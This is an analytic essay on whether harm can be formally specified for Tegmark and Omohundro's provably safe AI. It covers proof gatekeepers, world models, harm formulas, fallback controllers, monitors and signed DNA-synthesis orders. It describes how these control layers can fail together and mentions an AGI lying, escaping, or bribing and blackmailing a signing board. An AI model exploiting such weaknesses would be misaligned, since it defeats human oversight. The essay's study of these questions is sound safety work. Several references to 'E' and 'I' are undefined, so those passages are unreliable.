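# Can harm be formally specified? The objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe AI

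## The proposal, and the objection that safety cannot be specified

Provably safe AI is a proposal that powerful AI systems, and the machines they act through, should run only with a mathematical proof that they obey requirements chosen by humans. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). The objection is that safety cannot be formally specified. Some requirements can be written as formulas. For example, a machine might have two motors that must never run in opposite directions. If v₁(t) and v₂(t) are the speeds of the motors at time t, positive one way and negative the other, the requirement is that v₁(t) × v₂(t) ≥ 0 for every t. This formula captures everything the engineer meant, and a computer can check a control program against it. But nobody has a formula for "do not harm humans", and it is unclear which quantities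 would appear in one. Critics conclude that proof works for requirements like the one about motors but fails for those that would address the original worries about AI.

### How a proof of safety is supposed to work

A formal specification is a requirement written in a mathematical language, so that a described system either meets it or does not. Formal verification means proving that the system meets it. Unlike a test, which checks only some inputs, a proof covers all of them, including cases no tester thought of. Engineers have done this for a few large pieces of software. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, lists an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols, but notes that the method remains rare in industry.

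A requirement about motor speeds concerns only the machine, but one about people or pathogens concerns the machine's surroundings. Proving anything about those surroundings requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of them used to predict the system's effects. The verifier is the program that establishes or checks that the specification holds, given the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to the family of approaches that combine a specification, a world model and a verifier. Its definition sets three conditions. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect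 to the world model. The world model must cover every future effect that bears on the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program, so the recipient need not trust the supplier. This works because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a complete checker for Metamath, a formal system for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. A gatekeeper applies the same arrangement to AI output of any kind. It is a trusted checker that lets the output take effect only if the attached proof passes. The British research agency ARIA (2024) launched a programme to build one, and gave electricity grids and clinical trials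 as examples of possible uses.

### What the 2023 paper promises, and what it leaves open

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the making of proof-carrying code into four steps:

1. discover the algorithms and knowledge that the task needs;
2. write the specification;
3. write code that meets it;
4. prove that the code meets it.

Neural networks would do much of the discovering, and AI would then turn what they have learned into ordinary code with a proof attached. The finished product would generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Sensitive hardware, from graphics chips to drones, would run only with a valid proof.

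They say little about step 2. They want to keep it "in the hands of humans, but assisted by AGI" (artificial general intelligence), so that the specification covers all desirable properties. In their view, the "two really hard steps" are the code and the proof. To the frequently asked question of whether it is premature to work on provable safety before anyone can formally specify "Don't harm humans", they answer no, because the method can bring "huge wins for AI safety even from things that are easy to specify". Their leading example is computer security, where they say it is quite easy to write the requirement that nobody gains access without valid credentials. This is a fair answer to the question as worded. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, similarly argues for verification on the grounds that securing only what engineers can formally define still removes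 many of the openings that an AI agent could exploit.

Tegmark and Omohundro also promise more than easy wins. They write that a developer who wants certainty that an AGI will not lie or escape, and that it "never invents bioweapons", must impose these as requirements and refuse to run any version that lacks a proof of compliance. This advice assumes that someone can write the requirements down, which they treat elsewhere as an unsolved problem. One of their challenge problems is to determine which guiding principles, including Asimov's laws of robotics, can and should be made precise enough to serve as specifications.

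### The objection, premise by premise

Put in order, the objection runs as follows.

1. A proof of safety shows that a formal description of a system satisfies a formal specification.
2. Such a proof therefore rules out only those outcomes that the specification excludes.
3. For the outcomes that people fear most, such as harm to humans or help with a bioweapon, nobody can write a specification that excludes them and still lets the system do useful work.
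4. If engineers prove an easier substitute instead, some of the feared outcomes remain possible, and a capable or hostile system may well find them.
5. So proof cannot guarantee safety against those outcomes, however good the provers become.

The clause about useful work matters because a specification that forbids a system from affecting anything is easy to write and excludes all harm. Defenders accept the opening premises, which follow from what a proof is. Dalrymple and colleagues also partly accept the fourth, since they grant that a proxy that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop tracking it once a system optimises against the proxy. The remaining dispute is over whether the feared outcomes can be specified, and whether a cautious substitute could be good enough.

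"Nobody can write" can also be read in more than one way. An earlier essay, *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, distinguished three possible futures. In the first, people write down what safety is and find a version a computer can work with, so safety is formally specifiable. In the second, they write it down, mathematically or philosophically, but find no computable version, so safety is only informally specifiable. In the third, they never write it down. The essay concedes that the difference between the first two may be a matter of tools, since a job that takes ten times the engineering effort is in effect impossible. The objection does not depend on the third future, because it also succeeds if the specification arrives later than the AI it was meant to restrain.

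Andrew Dickson published the best-known critique of the proposal in August 2024. It covers several problems besides specification and sets out five challenges. First, proofs apply to systems of symbols, so at best they cover rough approximations of what a machine does in the physical world. Second, the gravest AI threats involve bodies, minds and societies that are too complex to model. Third, even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions; he cites a Google project that spent years mapping a millionth of one human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Fourth, advances in AI will not remove these obstacles until AI is superintelligent, which will be too late. Fifth, a proof about a physical machine is hard to rely on, because only intensive and continuing inspection can show that the machine is the one the proof describes.

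The second challenge concerns specification. Dickson points out that proving a chatbot never misinforms anyone would require knowing whose minds to model and what misinformation is. For example, a genuine photograph can mislead when posted out of context, but it is unclear whether that counts as misinformation.

Dickson's fourth challenge matters most for the four steps. He grants that AI is likely to help with proving theorems, but argues that the greater difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification, where he saw little sign of comparable help. This reverses the 2023 paper's ranking of the steps. If he is right, even a perfect prover would leave step 2 as the bottleneck. His case for expecting no help there is weaker. He says that human experts have already spent millions of hours on such models, and that an AGI is by definition about as good as a human expert. That is a reason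 to doubt quick progress, but he does not identify anything that AI could not do.

### Two different gaps

Dickson's arguments are easy to conflate, so it helps to distinguish two ways a flawless proof can fail to protect anyone. The formal specification may differ from what people meant by it (the specification gap), or the world model may differ from the actual world (the model gap).

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck on the design of the lander's navigation system. The tool explores every state the design can reach, so it can show that the design is free of certain errors for all legal inputs. It could not show that the rover would land, because a short circuit, a defective transistor or a problem during the physical descent could still have ended the mission. Dickson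 notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly a fifth of the risk to software.

Most of this is a model gap. A requirement for a safe landing is easy to write, such as touching down below a certain speed and tilt, but engineers have no description of the atmosphere, the parachute and every transistor that is exact enough to support a proof. There is also a specification gap, since the properties that PropCheck checked concerned the design's internal behaviour and not the landing, but engineers could close it quickly. The problem is worse for "do not harm humans", because even a perfect simulation of the world would not show the verifier which simulated futures contain a harm.

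Defenders acknowledge both gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues open their account of AI risk with the difficulty of writing a specification without leaving a "substantial gap" between what was specified and what was intended. On modelling, they reply that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort on asking directly which threats are plausible and why. But his objection is about the effort required, and it gives no reason to think that assumptions are safer when nobody has written them down.

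### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that there is no alternative to proof. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem (not his better-known incompleteness theorem). By this theorem, if a statement φ is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms T in the same formal language, then φ has a proof from T. It follows that if φ has no proof from T, some structure satisfies T and violates φ. They add that because computers have only finitely many states, a safety property without a proof can be violated, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well discover how.

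For a finite machine with a complete description, the conclusion is correct and hardly needs Gödel. If you list every state the machine can reach, either a forbidden state is on the list or the list proves that the machine is safe. But the list can be impractically long, since a machine with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states this precisely. For a fixed finite structure, the safety question is always computable, but it is intractable in the worst case. So a failure to find a proof is weak evidence of a flaw. And if T describes the machine only loosely, the structure that violates φ may be some other machine that fits the same description.

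The larger difficulty is that the theorem relates two formal objects, so φ must already be a statement in a formal language, and T must already describe whatever φ is about. The theorem cannot be applied to "this robot harms no human" because that property has not been written as a formula. The resulting lack of a proof is not evidence either way about whether the robot is dangerous. An engineer can substitute a narrower statement, such as that the arm stops whenever its sensor reports a person within a metre. The theorem applies to that statement, but the statement does not cover other ways the robot might hurt people.

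Omohundro used the theorem again in his reply to Dickson, but made a more modest claim. He wrote that if a system does guarantee a property, a proof exists, and that making the proof explicit has many benefits. He added that he was not claiming formal methods could find the rules for any safety property one might want. His argument is right for properties that someone has already formalised, but it does not answer the objection that safety cannot be specified.

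Several 2026 papers challenge the proposal by proving limits on verification. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* includes a theorem that no universal procedure can certify the safety of highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and tractably. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* derives a limit on every sound verification system whose proofs a computer could list one by one, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* presents an impossibility theorem for gatekeepers. Omohundro had already answered a similar argument based on the halting problem, and his answer still applies. Engineers need not verify arbitrary programs, because they can design the ones they use to be verifiable. These theorems don't address whether safety can be specified, because they take the property to be certified as given.

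### Certainty, or a bound on probability

Dickson said the advocates believe that complex AI systems in the physical world can have failure rates of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe replied that this was unfair to guaranteed safe AI, because the specification may refer to probabilities and the verifier may provide a bound on the chance of failure instead of a proof that failure never happens. Dickson answered that the 2023 paper introduces probability only near the end, among its challenge problems. He added that weak bounds are of little use against adversaries, since a DNA synthesis machine that makes a pathogen one time in a hundred is not safe. He also suspected that a guarantee with 50 per cent confidence would need nearly as detailed a model as one with 100 per cent.

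Each is right about the text he has in mind. Tegmark and Omohundro do write about what is "provably impossible", and leave proofs of probability bounds for others to work out. Dalrymple and colleagues accept any sound upper bound on the probability of failure, with zero as a special case. But a bound could be far lower than one in a hundred. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares the aim to the risk standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, which tolerate failure only at very low rates. The same document describes even a formal proof as a 100% guarantee only "given specified assumptions".

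Probability helps with the gap between the world model and the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that a proof shows a system meets its specification for n steps, and that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, this is about 37 per cent, so guarantees over many steps require very good models. The calculation has no term for a specification that fails to express what people meant. To prove that the probability of harm is below one in a million, one must still say which events are harms. The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows a distribution of candidate specifications, but that only helps if an adequate one is among them.

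Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, say they do not want humanity to wait for a proof of safety. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, and probably not worthwhile even if it were possible. They approve of society taking justified risks, and they object because they think the present danger is extreme, not because some small risk remains.

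They doubt proofs because of the model gap, and their example is the rowhammer attack. A proof based on the circuit diagram may show that a program cannot change a certain memory cell, but an attacker can change it anyway by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side, which disturbs it electrically. Omohundro cites the same attack in support of proofs. He argues that engineers should model the electrical effect formally and then have AI rewrite programs so that they provably never produce the dangerous pattern of access. That would deal with rowhammer, which researchers have already found and described, but the new proof, like the old one, would not cover a physical effect that nobody has noticed yet.

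## "Do not harm humans": defining harm, or listing states to avoid

Dalrymple and colleagues' first example of a safety specification is a ban on harming humans. They write that the ban would become a well-defined formal specification given formal definitions of harm and causation. They admit that neither is easy to formalise in general, but they cite existing proposals, including two papers on harm that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, one of their co-authors, wrote with two colleagues. Since formulas for harm exist, the objection depends on how much of the meaning of "harm" they contain and how much the person applying them has to fill in.

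### Harm as a comparison

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. The harm done by an action a, in circumstances x and with outcome y, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every possible y*. Here ā is a baseline action that someone has chosen for comparison, y* is an outcome that might have followed from it, and U measures the person's wellbeing. In words, harm is the wellbeing that the person lost compared with the baseline, averaged over what the baseline might have led to. Cases in which she would have been no better off count as zero.

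The probability in the formula is about what would have happened to this person, which nobody can observe. It is calculated from a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others and on background factors such as a patient's genes. To work out what would have happened, you keep the background factors fixed, change the action and solve the equations again.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment A cures 60 per cent of patients, and the disease runs its course in the rest. Treatment B cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. If the baseline is no treatment, and survival counts as 1 and death as 0, then 100 patients divide as follows.

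| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Would have lived untreated, and live | 50 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, but live | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |
| Would have lived untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |

Eighty patients survive under either treatment, so survival rates cannot distinguish the two. But B kills ten people who would have lived and A kills none, so the expected harm is 0.1 for B and 0 for A. This fits Richens and colleagues' claim that doctors systematically favour A. They also prove that, under mild conditions, if an objective depends only on actions and outcomes, and not on what would have happened otherwise, the environment can always change so that pursuing that objective does needless harm.

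The figure of ten depends on the causal model's assumption that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have lived untreated and patients who would have died. A trial cannot check this, because no patient is both treated and untreated. The same trial results would also occur if B killed only people who were going to die anyway (a harm of 0) or only people who were going to live (a harm of 0.2). When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest a cautious upper bound that needs only trial data. The harm cannot exceed the share of patients who would live untreated or the share who die when treated, whichever is smaller. In the example, the bound is 0.2 for both A and B, so it does not capture the difference between them that motivated the definition.

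### A rival definition, and different numbers

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead says that an act harms someone if it leaves her below a default level of wellbeing, and if the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. The definition compares the act with every available alternative, not with a single baseline. Their *Quantifying Harm* (2022) applies this approach to the two treatments, with a cure as the default, and finds that B harms 20 per cent of patients, because it causes every death that follows it. A harms 16 per cent, because 20 per cent of patients die after receiving it and four fifths of those would have survived on B.

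Both definitions rank A as less harmful, but a specification also needs a threshold for acceptable harm. If the rule were that a treatment may harm at most 5 per cent of patients, A would pass under one definition and fail under the other.

Beckers and colleagues also object to using no treatment as the baseline, because a doctor who treats nobody then harms nobody, even though half the patients die. An absolute ban on harm would forbid B even if it were the only treatment available, and 50 patients in every hundred would die instead of 20. Richens and colleagues avoid this result because, instead of banning harm, they multiply it by a weight λ and subtract it from expected wellbeing. In this example, B beats no treatment as long as λ is below 3. This seems a sensible way to make decisions, but someone still has to choose λ.

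The formula can be useful where people agree on its inputs. Richens and colleagues applied it to doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a model fitted to clinical trials, measured wellbeing by the reduction in symptoms, and took a dose of zero as the baseline. A dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent.

### What the formulas leave open

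Outside such settings, whether someone did harm often depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose a patient dies because someone did not give her treatment A. If that person was a doctor whose guidelines required the treatment, the natural baseline is giving it, so the doctor harmed her. If it was a passer-by with no duty of care, the natural baseline is doing nothing, so on this definition the passer-by did no harm. For omissions, people must therefore judge who owes what to whom before they can calculate harm. Beckers and colleagues have the same difficulty with their default level. In their example, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. They offer no general method for choosing the default. They also leave open whose measure of wellbeing to use. When a parent refuses a child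 ice cream, for example, the parent's measure may be more suitable than the child's.

Whether an act counts as harm also depends on which actions are listed as available. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds. Its maker allows drivers ten seconds to take over, so the car does not alert the driver, Bob, and steers into a safety fence. Bob is hurt, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. If the car can only steer or do nothing, both options harm Bob under the definition, and a plain ban on harm would leave the car with no permitted action. Beckers and colleagues therefore define "strict harm", which excludes an act when the alternative would have been worse. Steering into the fence is then acceptable. But Bob says he would have avoided both the vehicle and the fence if the car had alerted him. If alerting him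 is added to the list and he is right about his driving, steering counts as strict harm. Beckers and colleagues say their analysis does not settle this dispute and is not meant to. It shows exactly what the two sides disagree about, which is useful in court, but the disagreement must be settled before a system can be verified.

A definition of harm needs a separate rule for causes that pre-empt other causes. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so comparing outcomes with and without Alice's theft implies that she did him no harm. An AI system that used this comparison could freely injure people whenever something else was about to injure them. Richens and colleagues fix this by ignoring the effect of Alice's act on Eve. But they also describe a case where Eve is about to torture Bob to death and Alice, who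 cannot stop her, shoots him painlessly. This case has the same equations as one where a small theft prevents a larger one. Many people would say that the thief harmed Bob but the shooter did not, so someone has to decide case by case which effects to ignore.

Beckers and colleagues' definition of causation lets you hold other facts as they actually were when you ask what a different act would have led to. This rule handles the theft, but Richens and colleagues reply with a counterexample. An officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sniper would have shot the soldier. The rule lets you hold fixed that the other sniper did not fire, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, although nothing he could have done would have saved him.

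Specifying harm to many people requires further choices. Adding up individual harms treats a policy that hurts 1,000 people at random like one that hurts 1,000 members of a single poor minority. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a penalty when the average harm to a group exceeds the general average by more than a threshold, but someone must list the groups in advance and set the threshold and the penalty. They also let the user give small probabilities more or less weight, because people tend to ignore the risk of a fatal car journey and exaggerate unfamiliar dangers. This may describe people well, but it is risky in a specification for powerful AI. A rule that treated a one-in-a-million risk of death as zero would permit exposing eight billion people to that risk, with 8,000 expected deaths.

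Harm can therefore be defined mathematically. Given a baseline, a measure of wellbeing, a causal model and rules for the difficult cases, each definition gives a definite answer. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the time needed to find that answer probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect this to matter little in practice because most models will be small, which is plausible for a court case about one crash but not for an AI system acting across a whole economy. The larger problem is that most disagreements about harm are about which inputs to use, and no one has a general method for choosing them.

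### The chatbot that must not misinform

Andrew Dickson's example of a chatbot that never misinforms anyone is harder still to specify, because the harm occurs in a reader's mind. Suppose 900 of a town's 1,000 people are vaccinated against a disease, which then kills 1 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the others. Nine vaccinated people and five unvaccinated people die. A chatbot that says most of the dead were vaccinated is telling the truth. A reader who knows how many people were vaccinated learns something accurate, but one who doesn't may conclude that the vaccine is useless. Since the chatbot's sentence is the same in both cases, a specification could distinguish them only by referring to what each reader already believes.

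Dalrymple and colleagues see the same difficulty with harmful advice from chatbots. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. They consider instead requiring that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody can yet reliably read a chatbot's beliefs. They add that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases.

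Nora Ammann, another co-author of that paper, went further in a reply to Dickson and other critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She wrote that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety in it seems intractable. She also thinks the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out over large numbers.

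This is a substantial concession, since Ammann aims the approach at AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly, partly because they could exploit human psychology. One commenter on her post asked how anyone would write a specification that rules out such exploitation, or build a sound overapproximation of human psychology (a model that covers at least every way a person might really react).

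The only answer came from another reader, who built on a different part of Ammann's post, where she suggested requiring a proof that the AI's solution to a problem is the only correct one. The AI could then either give that solution or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. The reader proposed to assume that messages of fewer than N bits cannot manipulate people, and to let people consult the AI at most N times. This avoids defining manipulation, but the reader admitted that nobody knows a safe value for N, and that information could also leak through the time or energy the AI uses. The scheme might suit an AI that solves equations, but it would not allow a conversation, since a page of ordinary text carries well over a thousand bits.

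### Listing states to avoid

In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions. Ammann's main answer on specification does something similar for engineering. For one particular setting, designers can list the states that the system must never enter (an avoid-set) and specify separately what it should achieve, without defining harm or writing down everything people value. Such a list needs no baseline and no theory of causation, but it cannot express distinctions that depend on what would have happened otherwise. For example, a limit on the number of deaths would treat A and B alike.

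Ammann combines the avoid-set with a fallback controller, a simple, trusted system that can take over from the AI. The designers then only have to prove that the fallback can still avoid the states in that set after the AI's next step or two, rather than prove that everything the AI might do is safe.

For example, suppose that a chemical tank must never be hotter than 50°C. The AI can raise the temperature by at most 2°C in one step. If the fallback takes over, the temperature may rise by another 3°C before it starts to fall. The AI may therefore act at a temperature T only if

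T + 2 + 3 ≤ 50,

which means at 45°C or below. From 45°C, the worst case is 47°C after the AI's step and 50°C at the peak. From 46°C the peak could be 51°C, so the fallback must already be in control. If the fallback always cools the tank to 45°C or less before handing back control, the same argument applies at every step, and the tank never exceeds 50°C however long it runs. The proof needs no knowledge of how the AI works or what it is trying to do.

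The calculation can account for uncertainty by adding a margin. If the thermometer may read 1°C too low, the AI may act only when it shows 44°C or less. In a sound overapproximation like this one, the model only has to give a limit that the temperature will not exceed, rather than predict the temperature itself. But if the margins are too large, the system may be useless. If the AI could add 10°C in a step and the fallback might overshoot by 25°C, the AI could act only at 15°C or below, which might be too cold for the tank to be of any use. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's post, dismissed the idea that sound models can be made tight enough to be useful. The tank example suggests that this depends on the system. Engineers can measure how fast a tank heats up, but nobody has comparable limits for how far a conversation can change someone's mind. A conversation also has no fallback,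 because no backup system can make a person forget what she has read.

The proof also depends on someone having chosen 50°C. If the tank's lining gives off a poisonous vapour at 48°C, the AI can obey the specification and still poison the workers. Ammann suggests that the fallback arrangement reduces the need for a general notion of safety, because designers verify only that the system remains recoverable. This makes the proof easier, but not the specification. A system is recoverable only if the fallback can bring it back without entering a forbidden state, so the designers must already know which states to forbid.

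This may be good enough for a tank, because chemists know a great deal about which temperatures are dangerous and engineers have long worked with such limits. Ammann recommends the approach for fields where the science is solid and chaotic effects do not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She expects many narrow applications to add up to broad protection. It is less clear what to list when a machine moves among people. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which repeats the original requirement without listing any states to avoid.

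### Guarantees and monitoring

Ammann adds a monitor that compares what happens during operation with what the world model predicted, and hands control to the fallback if they differ. Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but wrote that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

Taken literally, this is a mistake about what the guarantee covers. The proof about the tank shows that the temperature stays within the limit if the AI adds at most 2°C per step and the fallback overshoots by at most 3°C. It doesn't show that these figures are right, but a monitor can test them. Suppose the tank is at 42°C and jumps by 3°C in one step, to 45°C. The rule would let the AI act again, and a second jump of 3°C would lead to a peak of 51°C. With a monitor, the first jump reveals that the model is wrong, the fallback takes over at 45°C, and the temperature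 peaks at 48°C, preventing an accident that the proof alone would not have prevented. Monitoring helps only when there is some margin left, however. If the first 3°C jump happens at 45°C, the monitor reacts too late and the temperature peaks at 51°C.

Hatfield-Dodds has a stronger case against the way advocates talk. He complained that they discuss well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, and the need for rigorous guarantees on advanced AI when asked why it matters. Another commenter, who works on guaranteed safe AI, came close to agreeing. He described the approach as adding slices of "swiss cheese", meaning imperfect layers whose holes ideally do not line up, and said that this makes "guaranteed safe" a misnomer. He still values the proofs because they confine any error to the world model and the specification. Not every participant accepted the comparison,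 and one suggested that it fits the whole range of safety measures better than guaranteed safe AI by itself. Dalrymple and colleagues had already recommended "defence in depth", with several layers of protection, so the layered view was not a concession to critics.

Layers multiply protection only if they fail independently. If two safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, both fail together one time in ten thousand. A proof and a monitor can come close to this when the danger is a wrong world model, because the monitor checks the model against fresh data. They do not when the danger is a wrong specification. If the vapour forms at 48°C and the temperature behaves exactly as predicted, the proof is valid, the monitor detects nothing unusual, and the fallback never starts. All three fail together because they rely on the same figure of 50°C.

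## A DNA synthesis machine that refuses dangerous orders

A DNA synthesis machine makes DNA from a sequence that the user supplies, written in the four letters that stand for DNA's building blocks. Laboratories need such DNA for research and developing medicines, but someone could also use it to make a pathogen. Safety should be easier to specify here than for a robot that moves among people, because the only question is whether the machine should fill each order.

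Tegmark and Omohundro discuss the machine in response to a scenario in which terrorists use an AGI to design a virus and hire a laboratory to make its DNA. With provably safe infrastructure, they write, synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety". The 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues describes a less strict version, in which an AI "bioengineering agent" verifies for each sequence that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. Neither paper gives the formula to be proved. Three candidates for the formula have since emerged in the debate, and they differ in how much biology they require and in who decides what is dangerous.

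### "This sequence cannot harm a human"

The most direct specification is that the sequence cannot harm a human. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, took the proposal this way and argued that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do to a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of two billion atoms. To keep the problem manageable, they chose a "minimal cell", which is much simpler than a human one. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year contains 26,280 periods of 20 minutes. Even if human cells were no harder to simulate, following one body for one year would take nearly 10¹⁸ times as much simulation. In 2025 the Illinois group reported simulating the minimal cell's whole cycle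 of growth and division, which lasts roughly 100 minutes. One body for one year would still take about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as much.

The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. Dickson cites a 1.4-petabyte brain map, finished in 2024, that covers one cubic millimetre containing about 57,000 cells. People had checked only hundreds of those cells for errors. Hatfield-Dodds made the same point in his talk, saying the proposal requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He noted that nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body is.

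Dickson's figures describe the science of 2022 to 2024, and Hatfield-Dodds's thousand years is a figure of speech. AI may well speed up biology, but better simulation would not settle what "cannot harm" means. The human insulin gene, for example, lets bacteria produce a drug that keeps people with diabetes alive, yet an overdose of insulin can kill. The machine must therefore refuse the insulin gene if the specification covers every possible use, and someone has to define proper use if it covers only that.

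A bound on risk avoids this all-or-nothing choice, but it requires estimating the chance that someone will misuse a sequence, which depends on who ordered it and why. The world model that Dalrymple and colleagues describe for this example covers only how molecular structures relate to disease, so nobody could calculate that chance from it. Someone must also choose the bound. If it were one in a million per order, a million orders could still lead to one harmful use on average.

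Nobody can currently supply this kind of proof for any sequence, even a harmless one, so a machine that required such a proof would not synthesize any DNA.

### A cautious substitute: keeping viruses out of cells

Nora Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that Dickson was asking for more precision than a guarantee needs. Predicting how many times an infected person will cough would require simulating a whole body. But she argues that to show a virus cannot infect anyone, it is enough to show that it cannot get into a human cell.

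Her test pairs each protein that the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells. For every pair, it models a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius to check whether the viral protein could help the virus enter. For example, if a virus encodes ten proteins and human cells display 5,000 kinds, the test has to model 50,000 pairs. That means simulating a lot of chemistry, but far less than simulating a body would require.

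Refusing every virus that can enter a human cell is a sound overapproximation of refusing every virus that can infect humans. A virus has to enter a cell to infect someone, so a machine that follows the first rule also follows the second. The specification refers to a molecular event that chemists could define, not to harm, which makes it a real answer to the claim that nobody can write such a requirement down.

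E also contains useful things. Many gene therapies use a modified virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, and the ability that makes them work also makes them fail the test. Ammann accepts that the rule would exclude some of them. She also says that a test based on how strongly proteins bind to human cells would catch many useful drugs. She suggests preparing an antibody against each potentially dangerous protein and refusing only sequences for which no antibody can be found. Hospitals could make the antibodies on the spot, and a monitoring network would look for the threats in the environment.

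The second rule is more useful, but it lets the machine make a virus that can enter a human cell as long as an antibody exists, which the first rule never allows. Whether people then stay healthy depends on how quickly someone detects an outbreak and how many doses hospitals can produce, and a proof about molecules covers neither. Ammann offers the scheme as an illustration and says it is too hard for current capabilities.

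The test also misses much harm because it covers only viruses that infect people. It does not cover toxins, bacteria that cause disease without entering cells, or diseases of crops and livestock. Dickson mentions DNA that someone inserts into human cells by gene editing, which does not require a virus that can enter cells by itself. Dalrymple and colleagues want their specification to rule out toxic chemicals too. Engineers could add more tests, but only for dangers that people have already thought of.

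The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the chemistry. Surface proteins vary from person to person, so the model must include every variant. If it omits a real way into a cell, the computed version of E does not contain all of I, and a dangerous virus can pass with a valid proof.

### Sequences signed by a safety board

Steve Omohundro's own suggestion needs no biology. In his 2024 reply to Dickson, he agreed that AI could not yet tell whether a sequence was harmful. He proposed that machines should make only those sequences that a governing body has cryptographically signed as safe. The board uses a secret key to compute a signature for each sequence it approves, and the machine checks the signature with a matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a different sequence. The specification is then

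for every sequence s that the machine makes, the machine has received a valid signature of s.

This requirement is about as clear as one that two motors never run in opposite directions. Engineers could hope to prove that the control software meets it, assuming nobody can forge a signature.

The machine would refuse even harmless sequences until the board approved them. This would matter most in research, where people often want DNA that nobody has made before. Omohundro suggests that a committee overseeing new research could sign such orders, and points out that committees already have to approve risky work in biohazard laboratories. Stricter review would make researchers wait longer, but rushing it would make the committee more likely to approve something dangerous.

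The specification permits harm if the board mistakenly approves a sequence, or if someone misuses a sequence that the board was right to approve for its stated purpose. The rule also has no effect on machines without the lock, and Omohundro complained in 2024 that many suppliers were selling synthesis machines with no controls for a few thousand dollars.

An AGI could also target the board. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that an AGI may persuade, bribe or blackmail people, which makes it risky to give small groups too much power. A specification could make corruption harder by requiring signatures from five of seven board members, but this would not help if all seven honestly believed that a dangerous sequence was safe.

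Whether the signed list answers the objection depends on what it is supposed to guarantee. The argument for safety has two premises:

1. The machine makes only signed sequences.
2. Every signed sequence is harmless.

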